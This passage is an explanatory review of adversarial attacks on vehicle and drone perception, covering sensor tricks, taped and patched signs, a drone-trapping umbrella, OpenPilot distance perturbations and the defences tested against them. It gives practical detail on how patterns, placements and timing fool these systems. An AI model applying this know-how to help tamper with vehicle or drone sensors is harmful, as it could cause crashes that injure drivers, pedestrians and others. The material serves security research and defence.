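| Heat lamp that leaves a false pedestrian | 0.5 to 3 m | Needs longer exposure by day | The lamp in view close to the time of calibration |

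On the iPhone, the change in brightness caused by the pulses fell by about 80% when the flashlight moved from 2 metres away to 8. For the false pedestrian, Bhupathiraju and Xie's team suggest putting the heat lamp on the back of a vehicle that stops in front of the victim at a traffic light. A car that waits there for a minute may drive off before its camera next calibrates. A larger heat source would work from farther away but would be harder to hide.

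An infrared filter blocks the disc on the sign, but it also removes the night vision that some cameras get from infrared. Other defences look for inconsistent readings. Domeke and colleagues discard an exposure whose brightness doesn't match the others, then merge the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, this cut the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. The simulated attack always corrupted only the long exposure. The unoptimised software added 109 milliseconds per picture, which is longer than three frames at 30 frames a second.

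For thermal cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues leave extreme hot spots out of the scaling and stop updating a pixel's correction if it has risen for too many frames in a row. Leaving out the hot spots restored pedestrian detection to between 96% and 100% in a test with the lamp beside a stationary person. For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues use the similarity scores from matching to detect when several matches look almost equally good, and then suppress the false distances.

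Radar and lidar can also help, because light pulses and heat lamps aimed at a camera do not affect them. They can confirm that an obstacle is real, but they may not be able to read a sign or detect which traffic light is lit.

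## How a misread input changes a speed or distance setting

A false sensor reading changes how a machine moves only if a controller acts on it, and the effect depends on how the controller uses the reading. In simplified form, cruise control compares two numbers and corrects the difference:

acceleration = K × (set speed − measured speed)

The constant K determines how strongly the car responds. The set speed is a stored target, or set-point. A sensor measures the car's speed many times a second, and the repeated cycle of measuring and correcting is a feedback loop.

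An attacker who wants 85 mph stored as the set speed needs only one wrong reading at the right moment. The control loop then works normally and brings the car to 85. A false speed measurement doesn't change the set speed, but the car settles at the speed where the false measurement matches it. If the sensor reads 10% low, a car set to 60 mph settles at about 67 mph. It returns to 60 once the measurements are right again, so the attacker has to keep them wrong.

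### A road sign and a stored set speed

McAfee's tape test is an example of a wrong reading that ended up in a set-point. The test cars were a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose camera system came from the Israeli company Mobileye. The wrong number passed through these steps:

sign → camera → Speed Assist → driver's double tap → set speed → acceleration

Tesla's Speed Assist, introduced in 2014, determined the speed limit, and a later update let the driver set the cruise control to that limit. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*, the driver had to double-tap the lever to do this after the camera misread the sign. The tape alone therefore changed only the number on the display, and the driver could see the incorrect 85 before adopting it.

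McAfee tested the Model X against various sticker designs 125 times over four days. With the single piece of tape, the camera read the sign as 85 in 25 of 43 trials, or 58%. McAfee told The Register that whenever the camera misread the sign, cruise control set the wrong target speed.

News accounts differ on how fast the car went. McAfee's report says only that the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The Register puts the speed at about 50 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) describes the cars as speeding up by 50 mph. That figure is the difference between the two speed limits, and McAfee did not report such an increase.

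A driver would probably have time to react. If a car accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, a fairly brisk rate for cruise control, it would take about 11 seconds to go from 35 to 85 mph. A driver who braked after 2.5 seconds would be going about 46 mph. McAfee also told The Register that collision avoidance, and possibly the following-distance feature, could reduce the risk of a crash.

As with other patches, the size of the tape depends on the norm. Suppose the sign measures 24 by 30 inches and fills a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the tape is three quarters of an inch wide. If the tape darkens every value it covers by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sizes compare as follows:

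| Norm | Tape | Every value changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | about 314 | 150,528 |
| L1 | about 250 | 4,722 |
| L2 | about 14 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.031 |

The tape changes only 0.2% of the values, but its largest change is about 25 times the usual limit.

McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not seem to make the same mistake, though the testing was "very limited". Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions dealt with the problem, but neither company had announced plans to fix the older cars. In a statement in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Mobileye said that the altered sign could also fool human drivers and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to drive the car. McAfee called the work "highly academic". The result applies to one old camera and one cruise control feature, so it is weak evidence of how newer production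 cars respond to altered signs.

### An earlier test on automatic wipers

A year before the tape test, researchers used a crafted image to turn on a Tesla's automatic wipers. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a Model S that had no ordinary rain sensor. Instead, a wide-angle camera photographed the windscreen, and a small neural network gave the image a rain score from 0 to 1. A controller combined the score with the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions to choose a wiper speed.

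In a digital test, the team replaced the camera's picture inside the car's computer. They could not calculate gradients for the network, so they began with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the patterns that had scored best. The rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and the wipers started working very fast, although the team could hardly see the difference between the original and altered pictures.

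The faint noise could not be used outside the computer because nobody can adjust every pixel a camera records. The team instead showed patterns on a television and used the car's rain scores to improve them. Scattered black and white dots raised the score very little, probably because the camera could not capture such fine detail. A coarser pattern that resembled water or living cells worked as well as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

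The wiper speed depends on the current score, so it should return to normal when the pattern disappears. The wipers lower the score by clearing real rain, but they cannot clear a pattern on a television, so the false signal can continue as long as the screen is in view.

Tesla replied that the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen, a situation drivers would not encounter on the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab reports that Tesla also said the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could choose the manual one. The visible pattern on the screen also differed greatly from the faint digital noise, so the digital result is not evidence that a hidden physical attack would work.

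### How a smaller box brings a drone closer

FlyTrap, the umbrella attack by Xie and colleagues, works through a feedback loop in which the drone estimates its distance only from the size of the tracking box and moves to keep that size constant.

By the same formula that gave the width of a road sign in a picture, a person of height s at distance d is f × s ÷ d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The drone starts at distance d₀, so it tries to keep the box at f × s ÷ d₀. If the umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw the box at k times its proper height, the drone moves until

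k × f × s ÷ d = f × s ÷ d₀

which gives d = k × d₀. A drone that starts 10 metres away settles at 5 metres when k is 0.5. The person's real height and the camera's focal length cancel out, so the attacker doesn't need to know either.

The factor k applies to the height or width of the box, not its area. A box with half the area is about 0.71 times as high, which would bring the drone only to 7.1 metres. Xie and colleagues define their "shrink rate" by area but use it as a ratio of lengths in this derivation, so their reported shrink rates do not convert directly into distances.

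A fixed k brings the drone closer but does not make it crash, unless k is tiny. To reach half a metre from a start of 10 metres, k would have to be 0.05. Xie and colleagues therefore designed patterns that shrink the box further as the drone approaches. The drone keeps moving forward as long as

k < d ÷ d₀

The value of k must be below 0.8 at 8 metres, 0.5 at 5 metres, and 0.1 at 1 metre. The team simulated how the umbrella would look at each distance and searched for one pattern that met the limit at all of them. The resulting pattern has smaller and smaller shapes nested inside one another. As the drone gets closer, its camera picks up finer detail, and the tracker locks on to a smaller part of the pattern.

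### Tests with known trackers and commercial drones

The team first tested the umbrellas on four trackers whose parameters they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box returned to its original size. This shows where the loop would settle but leaves out flight speed, wind and overshoot. The team tried seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

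Every umbrella brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but this is a weak test because some trials started within that distance. Whether the drone came within half a metre is more informative. Only umbrellas with the progressive design brought it that close, and both of those the team tried succeeded from every starting distance.

Next, they flew three commercial drones without knowing how their software worked. Each drone made ten flights.

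| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The two small drones started within 6 metres, so only the last column applies to them. They flew towards the apparently shrinking person at relatively high speed, so Xie and colleagues suspect that they lack checks the larger drone has. In separate demonstrations, the team caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella.

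Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked like a small standing person and did not use the progressive design. In digital tests, this type of pattern also transferred better between known trackers, with an average score of 13.1% compared with 4.0% for the progressive type. An attacker who doesn't know the drone's software may therefore have to give up the design that works best at close range.

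The umbrella's pattern seems to have caused the effect. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, and another patterned umbrella with similar colours also failed to produce it. The attacker has to aim the umbrella fairly well. In simulation, the attack tolerated aiming errors of about 10 degrees but became much weaker at 30.

Checking the tracking box for implausible changes offers only limited protection. One defence, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the box does not change over time as a pedestrian's would. It raised alarms for 60.7% of the original attacks, but for only 2.8% of attacks using a pattern redesigned to keep the box shaped like a person. VOGUES, which also checks the person's pose, raised alarms for 52.4% of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised false alarms for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas.

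### Whether people would notice the umbrella

The umbrella is plainly visible, so its stealth depends on whether it looks suspicious. Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, first showing them a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day. Of the participants, 58% did not notice the umbrella, 32.5% noticed it but paid little attention, and 9.5% paid special attention. Most participants (79%) saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day.

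Participants then compared the attack umbrella with eight ordinary ones from shops. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, which tied it for third place. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, and three thought someone could use it for something illegal.

These answers give some support for calling the umbrella inconspicuous, but the survey asked which umbrella was the most suspicious, so people who chose another one might still have had doubts about this one. The survey also did not show how the attack looks in use. The attacker points the umbrella at a drone, and the team found that crouching to hide the whole body made success more likely. A bystander might find this behavior odd even if the pattern looked normal.

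### Changing the distance to the car in front

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows down when needed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on how OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance product from Comma.ai, measures that distance. The attack's perturbations make OpenPilot's neural network overestimate the distance, so the controller speeds up to close a gap that is smaller than the network estimates.

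This error adds to the measured distance, whereas the umbrella multiplies it. Suppose a car is meant to stay 12 metres behind another, and the network overstates the gap by 15 metres. The measurement would match the target only if the car were 3 metres past the other car's rear bumper, so it hits the other car first. Stripes that cause errors in a stereo camera also work because the system relies on measured distance, but they make an obstacle look too close, which triggers braking.

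The attacker must be able to read and rewrite live camera frames, for example through a malicious software update. Zhou and colleagues mention screens and projectors as possible physical routes, but they tested the attack digitally, by changing the frames in software.

A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, which is too little time to run a long search from scratch. The attack software finds the car ahead and changes only the pixels within its outline. It reuses the perturbation from the previous frame, moving and resizing it as the car moves. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.015, or about 4 steps out of 255.

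The attack also starts only when the attacked car is approaching the car ahead and would cover the gap in less than a safe time, such as 2 to 3 seconds. In 1,000 simulated drives without a driver or safety systems, it caused a collision every time. When the same perturbations began at random moments and lasted between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, they caused collisions in only 3.5% of drives. Random noise added at the right moments caused collisions in 0.7%, so the attack needed both a crafted perturbation and good timing.

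### Which safety systems were active

The paper's introduction gives 82.6% as the success rate with a human driver and safety features present, but the detailed results show that automatic emergency braking was either switched off or received the same altered images as cruise control.

| Simulated driver and limits on commands | Automatic emergency braking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100% |
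| On | Off | 82.6% |
| On | On, using the altered camera images | 82.6% |
| On | On, using a separate, unaltered camera | 48.7% |

The limits on commands copy OpenPilot's own checks, which, among other things, prevent acceleration above 2 metres per second squared. The attack did not need to exceed these limits, so they did not stop it. A separate camera prevented about half of the collisions. In the other half, emergency braking started, but the gradual approach had left too little time to stop.

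The simulated driver brakes 2.5 seconds after a warning or after noticing something wrong, such as unexpected acceleration, a very short following distance or a visible change in the camera picture. In the main tests, the driver noticed a change in the picture only if its values changed by more than 15% on average. This attack's largest changes were about 1.5%, so they could hardly ever trigger that reaction.

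Zhou and colleagues then made the driver more sensitive, with emergency braking off:

| Average change the driver notices | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5% | 82.6% |
| 1% | 20.4% |
| 0.5% | 0% |

The result therefore depends on a small difference in assumed eyesight. In the panda test by Sen and colleagues, the median threshold for crafted noise was about 1.6%, under conditions that made the noise fairly easy to see. A driver would see the perturbation only on the OpenPilot screen, not through the windscreen, and should be watching the road most of the time.

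In a separate study, 30 people sat in a parked car and watched recorded drives on that screen. None said they would take over after watching a video with the perturbations used in the main tests, and fewer than 20% said so after seeing an enlarged still image. More than 75% said they would take over when the video or image contained random noise. The study measured whether people would take control, which is a stricter test than whether they noticed a change, so some may have seen the perturbations and chosen not to act.

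### From simulation to a real car

Zhou and colleagues also ran the attack on a 2020 Lexus with OpenPilot installed. The perturbations raised the estimated distance to the car ahead by an average of 16.2 metres when the Lexus was parked 10 to 50 metres behind it, and by an average of 15.3 metres on the road. In the road test, the altered frames went to a second copy of the network that did not control the car.

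For a full test, the team built a dummy car from plastic pipe, put a picture of a car's rear on it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed and followed the dummy at about 5 mph, but with the attack it hit the dummy even though emergency braking was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, less than the 2.5 seconds the team assumed a driver needs to react. The paper does not give a success rate for this test, so the result shows that a collision can happen on a real vehicle but not how often.

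Zhou and colleagues also compared the perturbations with false acceleration commands, which an intruder in the car's software might send. With emergency braking off, the false commands caused collisions in 81.9% of simulated drives, almost the same rate as the perturbations. When emergency braking shared the cruise control's camera, the false commands caused collisions in only 20.3% of drives, because the braking system still received the correct distance. The perturbations caused collisions in 82.6%, because they gave the braking system a wrong distance too.

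## What happens when attacks are tested on whole driving systems

The attack that made the Lexus hit a dummy car altered every camera frame while it was active, so the software had no correct readings to use. A sticker on a road sign usually fools the detector in only some frames, and later stages of a driving system can often compensate for those errors. An attack that works well in tests of the detector alone may therefore have no effect on the car.

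### Why a missed sign may not matter

An object tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame. It starts a track after a set number of detections in a row and deletes it after a set number of misses in a row. Baidu's Apollo driving system starts a track after four detections and deletes it after six misses, which is 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. One research tracker allows 40 misses, or 2 seconds at the same frame rate.

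Suppose a sticker makes a detector miss a stop sign in half of all frames, at random. The chance that the detector misses the sign in a given run of six frames is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. For a run of 40 frames, it is about one in a trillion.

The timing of the misses matters too. A car has to know about a stop sign only when it reaches the point where it must start braking:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

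| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

At 30 mph with hard braking, hiding the sign at 40 metres fails if the detector finds it again at 25 metres. Hiding it only within the last 10 metres also fails, because the car is already braking by then.

### Five stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

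*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks could make a car run the sign. It used the sticker method RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, which also put patterns on the sign.

They printed full-size altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 video frames per measurement.

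The team then used these rates in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulator provided the location of its own stop sign, and the team randomly deleted that detection as often as the real detector had missed the printed sign. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in a band, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there. The remaining detections went through a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

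The component-level success rate is usually the share of frames in which the detector misses the altered sign, averaged over the distance bands. The last column below shows the same average for a clean sign, calculated from the paper's results.

| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
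| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

None of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed. The result applies to cases where the car stopped properly for a clean sign.

The clean-sign column explains part of this. YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign beyond 20 metres, yet those distances counted as complete successes for RP2. The attack with the highest success rate therefore raised the miss rate only about 5 percentage points above the rate for clean signs.

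Most of the extra misses also occurred outside the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the car had to start braking about 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames, which was more than the tracker needed.

Deleting detections at random may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. Real misses probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames show the sign at nearly the same angle and in the same light. The tracker deletes a track after a long run of misses.

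### Designing the attack around the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. The first change concerned the sign's size in the picture. Older methods sampled all sizes equally, but a car approaching a sign records far more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's width in the picture, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. A car at constant speed covers the same distance between consecutive frames, so the number of frames near size s is proportional to 1/s². A sign 50 pixels wide is therefore four times as common as one 100 pixels wide.

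The second change limited the search to distances that affect the outcome, from the farthest point at which the detector could find a clean sign to the point at which the car had to brake.

| Attack and detector | Success over all distances | Success over the critical stretch | Cars that ran the sign after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
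| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Neither change alone raised it nearly as much. Slower cars were harder to fool because they can brake later, so the attack has to keep working when the sign is close and looks large. The 10% result at 25 mph also needed an extra term that favours smooth patterns.

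The original attacks' failure depended partly on the car's settings. The team also tested FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with other tracker and braking settings. When the car braked gently, the original attack made it run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. When the car braked hard, the attack caused no violations with either system's tracker settings.

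A gently braking car has to detect the sign from about 36 metres away, and YOLO v5 detected a clean sign in only a quarter of frames taken from 35 to 40 metres away. Some of these cars might therefore have run a clean sign too, but the published comparison includes no clean-sign results for these settings.

An older attack with a patterned T-shirt did better than the stop-sign attacks. It made the simulated car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version did so in 82%. All these attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector, and the study did not test them on a real car.

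### Thirty tests on four production cars

The same research group later tested cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without saying which four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

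They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, again using RP2, SIB and FTE. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This produced six patterns for each sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

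The team drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons with similar light. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The timing differed because these cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign.

| Car | Signs it reads | Combinations tested | Successful | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
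|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5 hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. FTE failed every time, although it had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car.

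### Signs that the car remembers

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

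Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to introduce a false one. Divide the approach into *m* windows, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. Let hᵢ be the chance that a hiding attack works throughout window i, and aᵢ the chance that a false sign registers in it. If the windows are independent:

chance of hiding the sign = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

chance that a false sign registers = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

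One failure ruins a hiding attack, because the car stores the real sign. One success is enough for a false sign. If every chance is 50%, the results are:

| Windows | Hiding a real sign | Planting a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

The team applied these formulas to outdoor measurements of stop-sign attacks, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and windows of up to one second. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. The two figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. When the attacks had to transfer to other detectors, the averages were 39.1% and 12.6%.

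Including memory had the opposite effect on the version of SIB that makes a detector see a stop sign where there isn't one. When the attacker knew the detector, this version's frame-by-frame success rate was only about a third of the hiding version's, but its estimated success rate with memory included was 87.6%. The estimate was 64.2% when the attack had to transfer to a detector the attacker didn't know.

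Independence between windows is a strong assumption. A pattern may work in every window or fail in every window, depending on how well it suits the car's detector. If the attack always succeeded in all windows or failed in all of them, memory would make no difference and both rates would stay at 50%. The formulas also use the share of frames fooled to approximate the chance of fooling a whole window.

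Memory can't explain all the results from the production cars either. The attacks fooled only C2, which has such memory, and failed on C1, which doesn't. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered at least as much.

When an attack makes a car read one sign as another, as in McAfee's tape test, the effect of memory depends on which reading the car keeps. The pattern has to work when the car is close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, or from far away if the first reading stays. The team did not test this.

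### How far the car tests can be trusted

Three runs are very few, since an attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of such tests. The 28 failed combinations are more convincing together, because they add up to 84 runs without a success.

The low speed probably made hiding attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, so it has 13 one-second windows in which to store the sign. At 35 mph, it takes about 2 seconds. By the formula above, an attack with a 50% chance in each window would succeed 25% of the time at 35 mph but only about 0.01% of the time at 5 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore succeed more often in normal traffic than on the parking roof, although motion blur and a shorter view of the sign could also change the results.

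The researchers also had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the original teams had published its code. In the original test conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the published ones, and their SIB did better (84.5% compared with 60.5%), so weak copies are unlikely to explain the failures. An attacker who could practise on the target car might still find an effective pattern that the researchers missed by transferring attacks from two public detectors.

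Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they count every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, and assume that all of a brand's models behave like the one in the study.

The measurements end at the dashboard display. They show whether the car recognised a sign, not whether it braked or changed speed.

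### False signs on production cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested the easier kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that a detector identifies as traffic signs.

They tested it on two production cars from leading brands, which they do not name. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The team placed the pictures in front of the cars or to the side and made ten runs in each situation. Between runs, they moved each car away and cleared its memory so that it would not affect later runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

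This fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. But the cars, signs and attack methods differed from those behind the 6.67% figure, so memory may account for only part of the gap. The attacker also had much more freedom here, because DiffSign designs a whole picture, whereas a hiding attack has to cover up a real sign with stickers.

A driving system also has to detect a false sign early enough to act on it. Ma and colleagues ran a simulated car past false stop signs ten times for each method. DiffSign made the car stop every time, while three older methods never did. In an outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the DiffSign picture from as far as 30 metres away, but SIB's only from about 15. The team concludes that the car detected the older patterns too late for them to affect its decision.

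The pictures looked less natural than the results on the cars might suggest. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find it odd.

### Rules that overrule the model

Some driving systems check a model's output against other information before acting on it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches on three open-source driving programs (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in the CARLA simulator. They had complete knowledge of each program's model and did not change the rest of its code.

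Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane fooled the models in TCP and NEAT, the two programs for which the paper reports steering results, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP's model planned a left turn. However, the program compares the planned path with the next point on its GPS route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. The attack pushed the car out of its lane only after the team switched off this rule. The attack on NEAT failed even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands.

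The team also replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, which is the most a steering attack on the model could achieve. The car stayed in its lane as long as the GPS rules were active. They estimate that these rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of places in the simulated town.

The rules did not prevent the braking attacks, because a car can stop without leaving its route. In the simulation, the team turned off realistic lighting on the patches to keep their colours accurate, which also helped the attacker.

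### Two pedestrians and a flower

An attack's persistence can matter more than the perturbation itself. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. They used Simlingo, the only one of 27 driving programs they examined that reacted properly to stop signs. Simlingo describes its camera images in words before it chooses an action.

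One pedestrian with the full pattern increased the number of false stop-sign reports, but the car never stopped in ten runs. It also never stopped in ten runs with two pedestrians who stood still and each wore half of the pattern. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

| Shirts on two walking pedestrians | Runs in which the car stopped for a "stop sign" |
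|---|---|
| Adversarial camellia | 5 of 10 |
| Ordinary camellia picture | 3 of 10 |
| Plain shirts | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish five stops from three. The detector used to design the pattern had identified the adversarial flower as a stop sign 32.57% of the time and the ordinary one 0.66% of the time. Most of that advantage seems to have disappeared in the full system, where a large red flower that stayed in view did almost as well.

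### Small research cars

In hardware tests from 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far attacks moved the steering of a small robot car travelling at 1 to 2 metres a second. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The average error, in the units of the car's steering command, was 0.018 without an attack, 0.27 under FGSM and 0.42 under PGD.

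These perturbations were about seven times the usual limit of 8/255. The team set epsilon to 1 after the software had rescaled the picture, which is about 57 of the 255 brightness steps. FGSM caused an average steering error of 0.27, the same as the false lane lines from a projector.

The PGD result is weak evidence about the effect of crafted perturbations. The search started from random noise of up to the full epsilon and then took ten steps of 0.01, so the steps could change each value by at most a tenth of epsilon. Most of the perturbation was therefore probably noise. In a separate test, plain noise in the camera picture caused an error of 0.20. PGD's calculations also cut the car's frame rate by 68.5%, so the steering relied on old pictures. The team did not measure crashes or departures from the lane.

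### Models that plan the route directly

Many newer driving systems use one large model that turns camera images into a planned path, often without a separate tracker for signs and vehicles. The results of attacks on these systems vary widely, even between models with the same task.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches with a single design that had to work across many recorded drives. The patches raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for a planner called DiffusionDrive. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its driving score, but digital attacks did substantial damage to it, so it was not robust in general.

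*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning as they drive. In closed-loop tests, where each action changes what the model sees next, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time on Alpamayo1 and 48% on the later Alpamayo1.5. Successful attacks often caused new safety violations, so feedback from the changing scene did not reliably correct the errors.

An attacker can also keep a pattern in view by moving it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes changing patches on a vehicle ahead of the victim's car, which let the attacker keep adjusting to the position of the victim's car as it drives. The patches also worked on a related version of the driving model that the attacker had not used to design them. Both versions process images with the same type of network, so this transfer is easier than the one from public detectors to the four production cars.

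## Whether a small epsilon predicts real harm

Most of the attacks that changed how a real vehicle behaved used visible objects, such as tape, a television screen or an umbrella. Those with a small epsilon, such as the perturbations that made the Lexus hit a dummy car, relied on access to the vehicle's software. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether tests inside an Lp ball are a useful guide to security.

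### Which attackers have to stay unnoticed

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers could only make changes that people cannot distinguish from the original. They did not find a convincing example. They sorted attackers by what limits them:

| Limit on the attacker | Example | What the attacker can still do |
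|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | None found | Very little |
| The content has to survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen |
| The input can't look suspicious | Someone on a banned list passing a face-recognition camera and guards | Wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face |
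| The input has to deliver something | Spam or malware | Change anything that leaves the advertisement or program working |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition | Anything |

A small epsilon describes only the attacker in the first row, and only loosely, because Lp norms match eyesight poorly.

The argument depends first on who looks at the input. People watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture. Often nobody looks. Borji argues that a service processing millions of images cannot have a person check each one, and that an attacker can wait until no one is watching.

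Whether a small epsilon predicts real harm also depends on what the attacker gains by staying unseen. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change can give an attacker deniability, or more time before someone discovers the attack. But an attacker whose invisible change fails can usually try a more visible one.

In some cases, fooling only the machine puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Suppose a driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. If another driver receives the fine and contests it, a person will look at the photograph and see the real number. A spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well would serve the attacker better.

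An attacker may also have an easier option than a small perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues compare subtly altering a stop sign with knocking it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and against any model. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind and accidents remove them.

McAfee's tape made a car adopt 85 mph as its set speed. A printed sign reading 85 might do the same, but knocking over the sign would not. The tape's advantage over a fake sign is that passers-by are less likely to report it. That is a reason to measure how suspicious an object looks, which epsilon does not do.

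### When a robust model is worth its cost

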